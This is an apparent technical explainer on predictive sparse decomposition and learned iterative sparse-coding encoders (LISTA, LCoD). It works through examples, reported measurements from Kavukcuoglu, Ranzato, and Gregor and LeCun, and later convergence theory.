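With α = 0, the best code is the exact code, 0.8. With α = 1, it is 0.65, halfway between the exact code and the prediction. As α grows without limit, it approaches the prediction, 0.5. The PSD-optimal code is therefore a weighted average of the exact code and the prediction, with weights 1 and α.

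The encoder's prediction then moves towards this average. Suppose α = 1 and the encoder has a gain of 1, an offset of 0 and a filter weight of 0.549, which produces the prediction of 0.5. Its error is 0.15. With a step size of 0.1, the gain rises by 0.015, and the offset and the weight each rise by 0.0225. The prediction for the same input becomes 0.54, and the next search would give a code of 0.67. If the encoder were trained only on this input, repeated steps would bring both the prediction and the code to 0.8. The prediction term would then be zero, and the code would no longer be a compromise.

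A real model uses the same parameters for every patch, so some error remains. The codes stay between their exact values and the encoder's predictions, and training fits the dictionary to these intermediate codes.

The prediction term can also keep a unit active when the exact code would set it to zero. For example, if the input is 0, α = 1, and the encoder wrongly predicts 0.3, the search returns 0.05. If the prediction were 0.2 or less, the search would return exactly zero. The search removes small false predictions and greatly reduces larger ones, which gives the encoder a sparser target than its own output.

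### Two identical atoms

Suppose the dictionary contains the same atom twice, with x = 1 and λ = 0.4 as before. Ordinary sparse coding determines only the sum of the two coefficients, which should be 0.8. Every split into nonnegative coefficients, such as (0.8, 0), (0.5, 0.3) or (0.4, 0.4), gives the same reconstruction and the same sparsity penalty, for a total of 0.36. A split with opposite signs, such as (1, −0.2), has a larger penalty because its absolute values add up to 1.2.

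The prediction term breaks the tie. If the encoder predicts (0.5, 0.1) and α = 1, the best code is about (0.57, 0.17). Both coefficients rise by the same amount, so the prediction alone determines their difference, which stays at 0.4. The input has most of the influence on their sum, which moves from 0.6 to 0.73, two thirds of the way to the exact value of 0.8.

Overlapping atoms in a real dictionary behave similarly. The reconstruction error outweighs the prediction term for changes to the code that greatly alter the reconstruction, but the prediction has more influence over changes that nearly cancel out. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues expected this to affect learning as well. They argue that if several codes are equally good under the original objective, the prediction term drives training towards atoms and codes that are easy to predict.

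The extra term also speeds up the search. For any α above zero, L has a single best code and curves upwards in every direction around it. In the two-pixel example, ISTA took 58 steps to remove the unwanted coefficients. With α = 1, a search by soft thresholding can reduce the distance to the PSD-optimal code by at least a third at each step, so less than 1% of the initial distance would remain after 12 steps.

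### From sparse coding to an autoencoder

At α = 0, PSD is ordinary sparse coding. The encoder updates in step 3 all contain α as a factor, so the encoder learns nothing from L and needs separate training. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tried this by learning the dictionary first and then fitting the encoder. Recognition accuracy was similar to joint training, and the separate encoder approximated the exact codes about as closely. However, its codes were usually less sparse, and training took considerably longer. The case for joint training in 2008 was therefore mainly about speed. Joint training is plausibly faster because it learns the dictionary and the encoder from the same searches, and each search starts from a prediction that improves over time.

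Setting α to zero does not require training in two stages, though. The system in *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021) uses a version of FISTA to find a sparse code that reconstructs the input well. It trains the decoder to reconstruct the input from this code and the encoder to predict the code.

When α is positive and finite, the code and the encoder affect each other, as in SESM. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues set α to 1 in all their experiments, and so did Ranzato in his thesis chapter on PSD. Since atoms have length one, changing one coefficient by 0.1 shifts both the reconstruction and the distance to the prediction by 0.1, so 1 is a natural value. But the experiments don't show whether 0.1 or 10 would have worked better.

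As α grows without limit, PSD becomes an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on its code, the same general form as today's sparse autoencoders. The encoder's learning signal also changes smoothly into the one from backpropagation. At the end of a search, the gradient in step 2 is zero, so for every active unit

2αeᵢ = 2dᵢᵀr − λ sign(zᵢ)

where dᵢ is the unit's atom. The left side is the signal that the encoder receives. The right side is the remaining pull from the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty at the code that the search found. In the one-pixel example, this signal is 0.3 with α = 1. With a very large α the code stays at 0.5 and the signal approaches 0.6, which is exactly what backpropagation would send through an autoencoder.

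Kavukcuoglu and colleagues remark that the autoencoder trains very quickly and produces good representations if the code isn't much larger than the input. When the code is highly overcomplete, they write, a finite α gives better features. They based this on additional experiments that they left unpublished in the 2008 report. A year later, Ranzato published a comparison in an appendix to his thesis. He learned 405 filters from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, five times as many units as pixels, with the same sparsity weight for both models. The table converts his signal-to-noise ratios into the reconstruction error as a share of the signal's variance:

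| Source of the code | Reconstruction error | Sum of absolute code values |
|---|---|---|
| PSD, encoder alone | 2.7% | 5.6 |
| PSD, search | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| Autoencoder trained without a search | 5.1% | 3.4 |

PSD's searched codes beat the autoencoder's on both measures. The two encoders are harder to compare, because PSD's predicted codes rebuild the patches more accurately but have larger coefficients. Ranzato concludes from these figures and the appearance of the filters that highly overcomplete codes need the search during training.

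His recognition test provides little evidence about this claim. PSD did slightly better than the autoencoder, but the test used 128 filters on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so the code had only half as many units as the patch had pixels. The evidence that a search produces better features in the highly overcomplete case is therefore limited to reconstruction, sparsity and the appearance of the filters. Ranzato suggested starting with the search to make the units differ from one another, then dropping it to save time.

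### Codes that a smooth encoder can compute

Bengio and colleagues interpret the prediction term as a regularizer, a penalty that steers training towards solutions with a desired property. Here, it favors codes that a smooth and efficient encoder can nearly compute. They contrast these with exact codes, which are "highly non-smooth or even non-differentiable" functions of the input. LeCun (2010) similarly notes in lecture slides that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the exact code.

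Two nearly identical atoms show how this happens. Suppose the atoms are (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1), which are about 11 degrees apart, and λ is again 0.4. The exact code is approximately (0.8, 0) for the input (1, 0.08) and approximately (0, 0.8) for the input (1, −0.08). The inputs are 0.16 apart, but their codes are 1.13 apart, about seven times as far, because nearly all the activity shifts from one unit to the other.

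If we add the prediction term with α = 1 and the encoder predicts (0.4, 0.4) for both inputs, the PSD-optimal code moves by only about 0.02. Normally the encoder's output would also change between the inputs, and the code would follow it. But that output is a smooth function of the input, and the encoder's weights and gains limit how fast it can change. A sharp switch between the two units would require large weights, which the encoder would learn only if they reduced its error over the whole training set.

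When the encoder can't reproduce a switch between two similar atoms, the PSD-optimal code stays stable but divides the activity between them or leaves more reconstruction error. Whether this is a loss depends on what the code is for. The smoother code blurs the switch if it reflects a real difference between two edges, but is probably more useful if the switch comes from noise in the pixels.

Bengio and colleagues also describe PSD as an autoencoder whose codes are allowed to differ from the encoder's output to improve the reconstruction. Both descriptions fit, since changing α can move the model closer to either one.

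In Olshausen's probabilistic interpretation of sparse coding, each image has a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to every code that could have produced it. The exact code is the peak of this distribution. Ranzato approximated the posterior with a separate Gaussian for each unit. He found that the means satisfy the same equations as the exact code for units whose mean is far from zero compared with their spread. An encoder trained to predict exact codes therefore approximates these means. The result is limited because it assumes that the encoder learns after the dictionary is complete, and because most units in a sparse code are close to zero.

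Bengio and colleagues extend the idea to joint training. In their view, reducing the reconstruction error improves the model of the data, and reducing the distance between the code and the encoder's prediction helps the encoder better approximate the most probable code.

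## How close do the predicted codes come to the exact ones?

PSD trains its encoder on codes found by a search that includes the prediction term, so the encoder never learns directly from exact codes. To measure how close the encoder's output comes to the exact codes, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used models with 64 code units to encode 20,000 test patches of 9 × 9 pixels from the Berkeley collection of photographs. They computed the exact codes with feature-sign search.

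For each comparison, they treated one code as the signal and its difference from the approximating code as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is 10 log₁₀(signal variance / noise variance), in decibels. At a ratio of s decibels, the error has 10^(−s/10) times the variance of the signal, which gives the last column of the table:

| Signal | Approximation | Signal-to-noise ratio | Error as a share of the signal's variance |
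|---|---|---|---|
| PSD-optimal code | Predicted code | 8.6 dB | 14% |
| Exact code | PSD-optimal code | 5.2 dB | 30% |
| Exact code | Predicted code | 3.1 dB | 49% |
| Exact code | Output of a separately trained encoder | 3.2 dB | 48% |

The predicted codes are a rough approximation of the exact ones. An encoder that always output zero would have an error of 100%, and PSD's encoder, with an error of 49%, removes only about half of that. If the coefficients average about zero, an error of 49% means that the distance between the predicted and exact codes is 0.7 times the length of the exact code. Ranzato writes that the trained encoder produces values "very close to the optimal ones", which fits the 14% in the first row better than the 49% in the third.

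Different kinds of mistakes can produce the same ratio. Suppose an exact code has five coefficients of 1 and 59 zeros. An encoder that finds the right five units but outputs only 0.3 for each has an error of about 49%. An encoder that gets those five exactly right but outputs about 0.2 for each of the other 59 has the same error. Multiplying the first code by a constant would correct it, but the second code isn't sparse.

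### The search and the encoder

The 49% error has two sources. PSD's search minimizes a different objective from sparse coding, so it returns a different code, and the encoder only approximates that code. Running the search after the encoder lowers the error to 30%, so PSD would not reach the exact code even with unlimited time for inference.

Write z* for the exact code, ẑ for the PSD-optimal code and f for the prediction. If z* and ẑ use the same dictionary and the same sparsity weight, the losses obey

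‖z* − ẑ‖² + ‖ẑ − f‖² ≤ ‖z* − f‖²

This follows from the shape of PSD's objective. Because of the prediction term, the objective at z* exceeds its minimum by at least α‖z* − ẑ‖². The sparse coding part is no larger at z* than at ẑ, since z* minimizes that part. The prediction term must therefore be larger at z* by at least the full excess, so α‖z* − f‖² is at least α‖ẑ − f‖² + α‖z* − ẑ‖².

The measurements fit this rule, since 30% and 14% add up to 44%, slightly less than 49%. This sum assumes that both kinds of code have about the same variance, because the 14% is a share of the variance of the PSD-optimal codes. In the one-pixel example from the previous section, the PSD-optimal code lay on the line between the exact code and the prediction. If that were true here, the distances themselves would add up, and the total error would be about 85%.

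A total so close to the minimum means that the two losses are nearly at right angles, so they affect different aspects of the code. This is probably because the search mostly keeps the encoder's division of activity among similar atoms, as it did with the two identical atoms. If so, much of the remaining 30% concerns how activity is divided among overlapping atoms. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

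The 14% also makes the encoder look more accurate than it is, because the prediction term pulls the result of the search towards the encoder's output. In the one-pixel example with α = 1, the prediction of 0.5 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 12.7 dB against the PSD-optimal code of 0.65. With α = 10, the PSD-optimal code is 0.53 and the ratio rises to 25.7 dB, although the prediction is still 0.3 away from the exact code.

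Some of the 30% may come from a difference in scaling rather than from the prediction term. PSD's objective lacks the factor of ½ on the reconstruction error, so it penalized activity half as strongly if Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used the same λ for both methods. For one pixel with x = 1 and λ = 0.4, this difference alone moves the best code from 0.6 to 0.8. Kavukcuoglu's doctoral thesis, *Learning Feature Hierarchies for Object Recognition* (2011), gives the same four ratios but includes the ½ in PSD's objective, so the formulas don't show which version produced them.

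### Whether the codes shared a dictionary

These comparisons make sense only if each unit corresponds to the same atom in both codes. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues state only that they trained the algorithms to learn codes with 64 units, and the theses of Ranzato and Kavukcuoglu contain no further detail, so it is unclear whether feature-sign search used PSD's dictionary or learned its own.

The measured ratio of +5.2 dB between the exact and the PSD-optimal codes suggests that the dictionaries were the same or closely matched. Two dictionaries learned independently would normally list their atoms in unrelated orders and with arbitrary signs, so their codes for a patch would be nearly uncorrelated unit by unit. The difference between two uncorrelated codes of equal variance has twice the variance of either, which corresponds to a ratio of −3 dB.

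PSD is meant to favour atoms whose codes are easy to predict. If the exact codes used PSD's dictionary, the same encoder might do worse than 3.1 dB with a dictionary learned by ordinary sparse coding.

### Joint and separate training

The encoder in the last row of the table was trained to predict exact codes. PSD's encoder learned from codes that ended up 30% away from the exact ones, yet its error is only about one percentage point higher. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues give no margin of error for the ratios, so this difference may be noise. Joint training therefore seems to barely reduce the accuracy of the predicted codes. The change of objective matters mainly to people who run PSD's search after training, rather than using the encoder alone.

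The two encoders have the same form, with 5,312 adjustable numbers for 64 units and 81 pixels. If the separate training ran long enough, its error of 48% should be close to the lowest that an encoder of this form can reach on these patches, which would make the form the main limit. Alternatively, both training procedures may have stopped at similarly poor solutions. Gregor and LeCun's 2010 experiments with deeper encoders are relevant to this possibility.

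The test was also fairly easy, because the code was only 1.4 times overcomplete, with 64 units for patches that have about 47 effective dimensions. A larger dictionary contains more atoms that resemble each other, so an encoder has more chances to activate the wrong one, and the error could well be higher. Ranzato's experiment with 405 units doesn't show whether this happens, because he measured reconstruction and sparsity but not the distance from exact codes.

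### Sparsity

Predicted codes are generally less sparse than exact codes at the same λ, partly because tanh almost never outputs exactly zero. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of code at equal measured sparsity when they tested recognition.

In Ranzato's experiment with 405 units, the predicted codes were less sparse than the PSD-optimal ones but reconstructed the patches slightly better, so the extra activity is not simply noise. An encoder's code can differ greatly from the PSD-optimal one and still describe the patch well.

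Ranzato also trained autoencoders with his smoothed soft threshold, which suppresses weak responses. At the same sparsity weight, the threshold autoencoder had a lower sum of absolute values than a tanh autoencoder (3.1 versus 3.4) and a lower reconstruction error (3.7% versus 5.1%). He trained both without a search and also held the threshold encoder's filters at a fixed length, so the comparison doesn't show what the threshold alone would do for PSD.

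### Stability on video

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also compared how exact and predicted codes change when the image changes slowly. They learned 128 atoms of 9 × 9 pixels with PSD and used this dictionary for both methods. They took 784 evenly spaced patches from each of 400 frames of "foreman", a standard test video, and recorded whether each code unit was positive, negative or zero. They set small predicted coefficients to zero, choosing the threshold so that both methods had the same average number of active units, about 4%, or five per patch.

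Ranzato's thesis gives the probabilities. The last column compares predicted codes from randomly chosen pairs of frames:

| Change in a unit | Exact codes, consecutive frames | Predicted codes, consecutive frames | Predicted codes, random frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive stays positive | 59% | 95% | 59% |
| Positive becomes zero | 41% | 5% | 41% |
| Negative stays negative | 60% | 94% | 54% |
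| Zero stays zero | 99% | 100% | 98% |

Units mostly switched on and off, and almost never jumped directly from positive to negative. They switched much more often in the exact codes. If the chance of switching off is the same at every frame, a positive unit stays on for an average of 2.4 frames in the exact codes and 20 in the predicted ones.

In the exact codes, positive units stayed positive between consecutive frames 59% of the time, no more often than in the predicted codes between random frames. The figure for random frames is surprisingly high. About 2% of units are positive at any time, so if every unit had the same independent chance of being positive in each frame, a positive unit would be positive again in a random frame only about 2% of the time. The frames must have much in common, or certain units must be active on most patches. Without a similar baseline for the exact codes,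 it is hard to tell how much of their 59% has the same cause.

A code can also be stable because it discards information. One that never changed would get a perfect score on this test. The results show that the encoder's codes avoid the flicker of exact codes, but they don't show whether the encoder's codes still reflect real changes between frames.

Kavukcuoglu blames the flicker on the search for a single best code with an overcomplete dictionary. He tested a search that instead approximates the posterior with a separate Gaussian for each unit, as Ranzato had done, with mean m and standard deviation σ, and uses the means as the code. In this search, the following expression replaces the absolute value |m| in the sparsity penalty:

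√(2/π) σ exp(−m²/2σ²) + m erf(m/(σ√2))

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The penalty is rounded at zero and approaches |m| as σ shrinks.

On 60 consecutive video frames, Kavukcuoglu measured the angle between each code and the next. Exact codes became less stable as he lowered λ from 0.5 to 0.01, which allowed more units to be active. The codes from the new search, all computed with λ = 0.5, were more stable than the exact codes. He left their effect on recognition to later experiments. Codes can therefore be stable without a feedforward encoder, although this search is iterative and so slower than one.

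### Distance from the true cause

An exact code isn't necessarily the best account of what produced the patch, and for photographs nobody knows the true code.

The two similar atoms from the previous section, (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1), show how large the difference can be. Suppose the true cause is the first atom with a coefficient of 1, so the true code is (1, 0). Noise then lowers the second pixel by 0.2, which turns the input into the second atom. With λ = 0.4 in PSD's convention, the exact code is (0, 0.8), which is 1.28 away from the true code. An encoder that can't distinguish the two atoms and predicts (0.4, 0.4) is only 0.72 away. Without the noise, the exact code is (0.8, 0), only 0.2 away from the true code, so the same prediction is clearly worse. Measured against the exact code, the prediction has a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 dB in both cases.

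## Why does a one-layer encoder miss the exact code, and how much do further layers recover?

PSD's encoder and the separately trained one both predicted the exact codes with an error of about half the codes' variance. Two years later, Gregor and LeCun argued that the encoder's form was at fault, for two reasons. First, tanh is steep around zero, so a weak response to the input becomes a small coefficient where the exact code has a zero. Second, each unit computes its output from the input alone, so units with similar atoms can't compete.

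Competition between units matters because atoms overlap. Suppose two atoms show edges at nearly the same angle, and the input matches the first. An exact search activates the first atom's unit, which accounts for the edge and leaves almost nothing for the second unit to reconstruct. This effect is called explaining away, and in ISTA it comes from the residual, x − Dz. A one-layer encoder never computes a residual, so it tends to activate both units.

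### An example with three atoms

Suppose the dictionary D has atoms (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and the objective is ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ with λ = 0.1. The second atom overlaps with both of the others. For the input x = (1, 0), the exact code is (0.9, 0, 0). The residual is (0.1, 0), and its inner product with the second atom is 0.08. Since this is less than λ, activating unit 2 would add more to the penalty than it would save in reconstruction error.

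The obvious one-layer encoder matches the input against each atom and applies the soft threshold to each match. The matches are 1, 0.8 and 0, so its code is (0.9, 0.7, 0). Unit 2 is almost as active as unit 1, although unit 1 alone is enough to represent the input. The two atoms reconstruct the input as (1.46, 0.42), with a squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.01 for the exact code.

Without a threshold or an offset, no choice of weights makes unit 2 respond to its own atom but not to the first or third. With weights (a, b), its response is a to the first atom, b to the third, and 0.8a + 0.6b to its own. If the first two responses are zero, then a and b are both zero, so the response to its own atom is zero too. Applying tanh doesn't help, because tanh is zero only when its input is zero. An offset would solve the problem for these three inputs, but it would make the unit respond to a blank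 patch.

An encoder with a threshold does better. With weights (2.25, 2.25) and a threshold of 2.25, unit 2 responds to the first and third atoms with 2.25, which the threshold reduces to zero. Its response to its own atom is 3.15, which the threshold reduces to 0.9, the correct coefficient. The other units also have suitable settings. For example, unit 1 can use a scaled-up copy of its own atom, (4.5, 0), with a threshold of 3.6.

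However, these settings depend on the input's contrast. If the input doubles to (2, 0), the exact code is (1.9, 0, 0), but unit 2 responds with 4.5 and outputs 2.25 instead of 0. If the input is the second atom at half strength, (0.4, 0.3), unit 2 should output 0.4, but its response of 1.575 is below the threshold, so it outputs 0. A one-layer unit can output 0 for the first atom at every contrast only if its first weight is zero. The exact search avoids this problem because its threshold acts on what remains after unit 1's contribution is subtracted from the input, and this remainder is the same at both contrasts.

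### What a few steps of search do

ISTA removes the false activation, but slowly. With L = 2, the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, the code for x = (1, 0) changes as follows:

| ISTA step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.345 | −0.055 |
| 3 | 0.580 | 0.325 | −0.081 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.185 | −0.035 |
| 25 | 0.894 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact code | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

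After three steps, unit 2 has lost less than a tenth of its initial activity. Unit 3 has become slightly negative because its atom can then cancel the brightness that the second atom adds to the second pixel. Both false activations disappear only as unit 1 gradually accounts for more of the reconstruction.

Coordinate descent is much faster here. It starts from the same matches, 1, 0.8 and 0, and first updates unit 1's coefficient, because that one would change most. Setting it to 0.9 lowers unit 2's match by 0.8 × 0.9, from 0.8 to 0.08. This is below the threshold, so the algorithm has found the exact code after one update. The same happens for the other two atoms, and at any contrast.

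Mixtures take more updates. For the input (1, 1), the exact code is about (0, 1.19, 0.19). The first update sets unit 2 to 1.3, and the algorithm then has to alternate between units 2 and 3 to correct that value.

### Learned ISTA and learned coordinate descent

Gregor and LeCun turned both algorithms into encoders. Learned ISTA, or LISTA, first computes z(0) = h(Wx) and then repeats

z(t) = h(Wx + Sz(t − 1))

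for a fixed number of steps. This is the one-line form of ISTA, in which h is the soft threshold and W and S come from the dictionary. LISTA instead learns W, S and a separate threshold for each unit.

The matrix S, which Gregor and LeCun call the mutual inhibition matrix, lets the units compete. In the three-atom example, ISTA's version has an entry of −0.4 between units 1 and 2, so each active unit pushes the other down by 0.4 times its own coefficient. Training can make the inhibition between two units stronger or weaker than in ISTA, and stronger in one direction than in the other.

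For 100-pixel patches and a 400-unit code, W has 40,000 weights and S has 160,000. Every step uses the same matrices, so a deeper LISTA needs more computation but no more parameters. With no steps, LISTA is a one-layer encoder with a soft threshold. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents the sparse autoencoder as a shallow case of LISTA.

Learned coordinate descent (LCoD) also starts from b = Wx. At each step it does the following:

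1. Apply the soft threshold to b, which gives a proposed value for every coefficient.
2. Find the unit k whose proposed value differs most from its current value.
3. Set that unit's coefficient to the proposed value.
4. Add the change in this coefficient, multiplied by column k of S, to b.

After the last step, LCoD applies the soft threshold to b once more and outputs the result. Each step uses one column of S, so with 400 units it takes 400 multiplications, compared with 160,000 for a LISTA step that doesn't skip zeros.

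Training is simpler than in PSD. Gregor and LeCun first learned a dictionary by ordinary sparse coding and then kept it fixed. For each training patch, they found the exact code z* by coordinate descent, ran the encoder, and adjusted its parameters by backpropagation to reduce ½‖z* − f(x)‖². Unlike PSD's encoder, LISTA and LCoD do not influence their targets or the dictionary. This makes the task harder, because the dictionary is not trained to make the codes predictable, but it also means the training error directly measures the distance from the exact codes.

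### Why learned steps can beat the original algorithm

A network can improve on ISTA because it can specialize in typical inputs, while ISTA has to be cautious enough for any input.

*Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (Ablin, Moreau and colleagues, 2019) shows that ISTA can safely take longer steps when only a few units are active. The constant L, which limits the step length, depends on the whole dictionary, but a smaller constant calculated from the active units' atoms is enough in this case. In the three-atom example, L is 2 for the whole dictionary but 1 for the first atom alone. Once unit 1 is the only active unit, ISTA with L = 2 halves the remaining error at each step, while a step twice as long would reach 0.9 immediately.

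For large dictionaries with random Gaussian entries, Ablin and colleagues give the ratio between the two constants as

((1 + √(ζγ)) / (1 + √γ))²

where γ is the number of atoms divided by the number of input dimensions, and ζ is the share of units that are active. With four times as many atoms as dimensions and 5% of the units active, the ratio is about 0.23, so the steps could be more than four times as long. A search can't simply use the longer steps from the beginning, because it doesn't know which units will remain active and would have to recalculate the constant whenever they change. A network can learn step lengths that suit typical inputs.

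Moreau and Bruna (2017), in *Understanding the Learned Iterative Soft Thresholding Algorithm with matrix factorization*, explain the advantage of learned matrices in a related way. ISTA in effect replaces the overlap matrix DᵀD with L times the identity matrix, as if the reconstruction error were equally steep in every direction. This makes each unit's update easy to compute but wastes effort in the flatter directions. Moreau and Bruna replace DᵀD with AᵀΛA instead, where A is a rotation and Λ is a diagonal matrix that can have a different steepness for each direction. If F is the sparse coding objective, the excess after one such step is bounded by

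F(z(t + 1)) − F(z*) ≤ ½‖R‖ ‖z(t) − z*‖² + δ(z*) − δ(z(t + 1))

Here R = AᵀΛA − DᵀD is the approximation error, which must be positive definite for the bound to hold. The term δ(z) = λ(‖Az‖₁ − ‖z‖₁) is how much the rotation changes the sparsity penalty.

A rotation that fits DᵀD well makes R small but may greatly distort the penalty. Far from the exact code, the error from R dominates, so a large rotation can help. Close to it, the distortion matters more, and the best choice is almost no rotation, which is nearly ordinary ISTA. Learning should therefore help mostly in the first few steps, as Moreau and Bruna found in their experiments. They also constructed dictionaries for which no good rotation exists, and on these LISTA was no faster than ISTA. Their argument compares upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that a network will be faster in any particular case, but the results on these dictionaries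 support it.

Gregor and LeCun point out that LISTA and LCoD are not guaranteed to approach the exact code if they run for more steps than in training. Because they specialize in typical inputs, they are also not guaranteed to work on inputs unlike the training data, such as those with a different contrast. The soft threshold changes a number by at most the size of the threshold, which is negligible if the number is very large. For a strong enough input, LISTA with a fixed number of steps is therefore almost a linear encoder, and no linear encoder can be right about all three atoms in the example. So whatever weights LISTA learns, it fails on some of these atoms when the contrast is high enough.

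In practice, normalizing the inputs avoids most of this problem, and Gregor and LeCun scaled all their image patches to the same variance. LCoD is less sensitive to contrast because it picks the unit with the largest change, and a stronger input doesn't alter that choice for any of the three atoms.

Behrens, Sauder and Jung (2020), in *Neurally Augmented ALISTA*, address a related weakness. They note that parameters trained to work well on average are often suboptimal for individual inputs. In their encoder, a second network calculates the step sizes and thresholds for each input as the encoder runs. This improved accuracy, and the improvement grew as the number of measurements fell relative to the length of the code.

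### The prediction errors of 2010

Gregor and LeCun measured the squared distance between predicted and exact codes on patches of 10 × 10 pixels from the Berkeley photographs. They removed each patch's mean, normalized its variance and discarded patches with little contrast. They used λ = 0.5 and two dictionaries, one with 100 atoms and one with 400:

| Encoder or search | 100 units | 400 units |
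|---|---|---|
| One layer, tanh | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| One layer, double tanh | 3.33 | 4.62 |
| One layer, soft threshold | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 3 steps | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| LISTA, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| FISTA, 1 step | 21 | 22 |

These are squared distances rather than shares of the variance, so they can't be compared directly with the 49% from 2008. But comparing the encoders helps to settle whether the encoder's form or its training caused the error, which the 2008 measurement left open. Replacing tanh with a soft threshold reduced the error by 62% for 100 units and 55% for 400, with the same kind of training and no additional layer, so the encoder's form was clearly a major limit.

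The steepness of tanh at zero accounted for more of the tanh encoder's error than the lack of competition, although explaining away is the more fundamental problem. Most units in an exact code are zero, so an encoder that gives each of them a small wrong value accumulates a large total error. With 100 units, the soft threshold removed 5.3 of the tanh encoder's error of 8.6, the first step of competition removed another 1.8, and the next six steps removed 1.0, leaving 0.5. With 400 units, the error was 10.7, and the same changes removed 5.9, 2.4 and 0.8, leaving 1.6.

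The double tanh, which is nearly flat around zero, did about as well as the soft threshold. Gregor and LeCun also let the network learn the shape of the function, first as a sum of bell-shaped curves and then as a series of straight segments. Both versions learned nearly a soft threshold, with slightly rounded corners, and reduced the error only a little further. So a better function for each unit would probably not have helped much, and the remaining improvement had to come from interaction between units.

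Additional steps helped less with the 400-atom dictionary. Seven steps reduced the soft-threshold encoder's error by 84% with 100 atoms, but by 66% with 400. One would expect this if more atoms resemble each other and more competition between them is necessary. The result also suggests that the error would be even larger for much more overcomplete dictionaries, which Gregor and LeCun did not test.

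### How much computation the learned steps save

FISTA, the accelerated version of ISTA, needed 18 steps to match one step of LISTA with 100 units, and 35 with 400 units. With 400 units, the saving in computation is less than 35-fold, because LISTA multiplies by S, which takes more work than FISTA's multiplications by the dictionary and its transpose when there are many more units than pixels. Without skipping zeros, one-step LISTA takes about 200,000 multiplications with 400 units, and 35 FISTA steps take about 2.8 million, or 14 times as many. With 100 units, the ratio is 18.

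Much of S turned out to be unnecessary. Gregor and LeCun removed the 80% of its entries that were smallest in FISTA's version of the matrix and trained the rest, which raised the error of a one-step network from about 1.6 to about 2.0. Approximating S by a product of two smaller matrices was less efficient. Removing entries probably works because most pairs of atoms in an image dictionary show edges in different places or at different angles, so they overlap little.

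LCoD saves even more computation when low accuracy is enough. Its error fell below 2 after 20 steps, which with 400 units add only 8,000 multiplications to the 40,000 needed for Wx. Ordinary coordinate descent took 100 steps to reach the error that LCoD reached in 5. With many steps, however, coordinate descent had a lower error than LCoD if LCoD's training had started from random matrices. Starting from the matrices used in coordinate descent reduced LCoD's error with many steps but seemed to increase it with few.

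An encoder that copies its weights from the dictionary predicts the codes of MNIST digits very poorly. With a code of 784 units for the whole image, coordinate descent without any steps compares the input with each atom and applies the threshold, like the first encoder in the three-atom example. Its squared error was 2,143, while an encoder of the same form with learned weights had an error of 1.07. The digits' atoms overlap so much that many units respond to every stroke, and learned filters can prevent most of this without any competition at run time. Further steps reduced the learned encoder's error to 0.66 after 10 steps and 0.51 after 50, while ordinary coordinate descent still had an error of 2.14 after 50 steps. The classification errors differed far less than the prediction errors.

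### When unrolled encoders converge

The 2010 experiments with LISTA came without a theory. The survey *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) lists LISTA's rate of convergence and the form of its best parameters among the questions they left open. Later answers depend on whether the goal is the exact code or the true code that produced the input.

In *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied recovery of the true code. They assume each input x is Dz plus noise, where z has at most s non-zero entries, and they give every layer its own matrices and threshold. They prove in their first theorem that if the outputs converge to the true code for all such noiseless inputs, then S must approach I − WD and the thresholds must approach zero as depth increases.

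Substituting this S into the update gives

z ← h(z + W(x − Dz))

which corrects the code by means of the residual, as ISTA does. Training can still choose W freely, but a network that converges can't choose S independently of it. The thresholds must vanish because a fixed threshold would keep shrinking coefficients that are already right. Building the relation between S and W into every layer removes many parameters, and in simulations it left the final accuracy unchanged and made the intermediate layers more accurate.

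Their second theorem concerns speed. If s is small enough, there are weights and thresholds for which the error after k layers is at most

sB exp(−ck) + Cσ

where B limits the size of the coefficients, σ limits the noise, and c and C are positive constants that depend on the dictionary and s. Without noise, each layer reduces this limit by a constant factor. ISTA generally converges more slowly than this until it has settled on the final set of active units.

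The theorem shows that good parameters exist but not that training finds them. Chen and colleagues tested this with 16 layers, a random dictionary of 500 atoms in 250 dimensions and codes with about 10% of their entries active. Training found parameters with the predicted kind of convergence. However, the theorem applies only to codes that are sparse enough for the dictionary, and neighbouring edges in an image dictionary overlap much more than random atoms do. The theorem is therefore weak evidence of how well LISTA can encode photographs.

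Ablin and colleagues consider convergence to the exact code instead. They prove that the deep layers of any LISTA network that converges to exact codes for all suitably normalized inputs must become ordinary ISTA steps with a learned step size. (The theorem assumes the relation between S and W described above, and atoms of length one without duplicates.)

The three-atom example shows why. If the input changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.01), the exact code remains (0.9, 0, 0). A layer that has reached this code must leave it unchanged for both inputs, so unit 1's filter can't respond to the second pixel and must point in the same direction as the first atom. Since this applies to every atom, W must become a multiple of Dᵀ, and only the step size is left to learn. A one-layer encoder can use other filters. For example, unit 2's weights of (2.25, 2.25) gave the right output for all three atoms without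 pointing in the direction of its own atom. Early layers can also use other filters, because only late layers are refining a code that is almost right.

Ablin and colleagues therefore proposed a network that learns one number per layer, the step size, and uses the dictionary for everything else. They tested it on 64-dimensional inputs with a dictionary of 256 atoms. It did better than LISTA when the sparsity penalty was high and worse when the penalty was low, because the steps can be longer only if few units are active.

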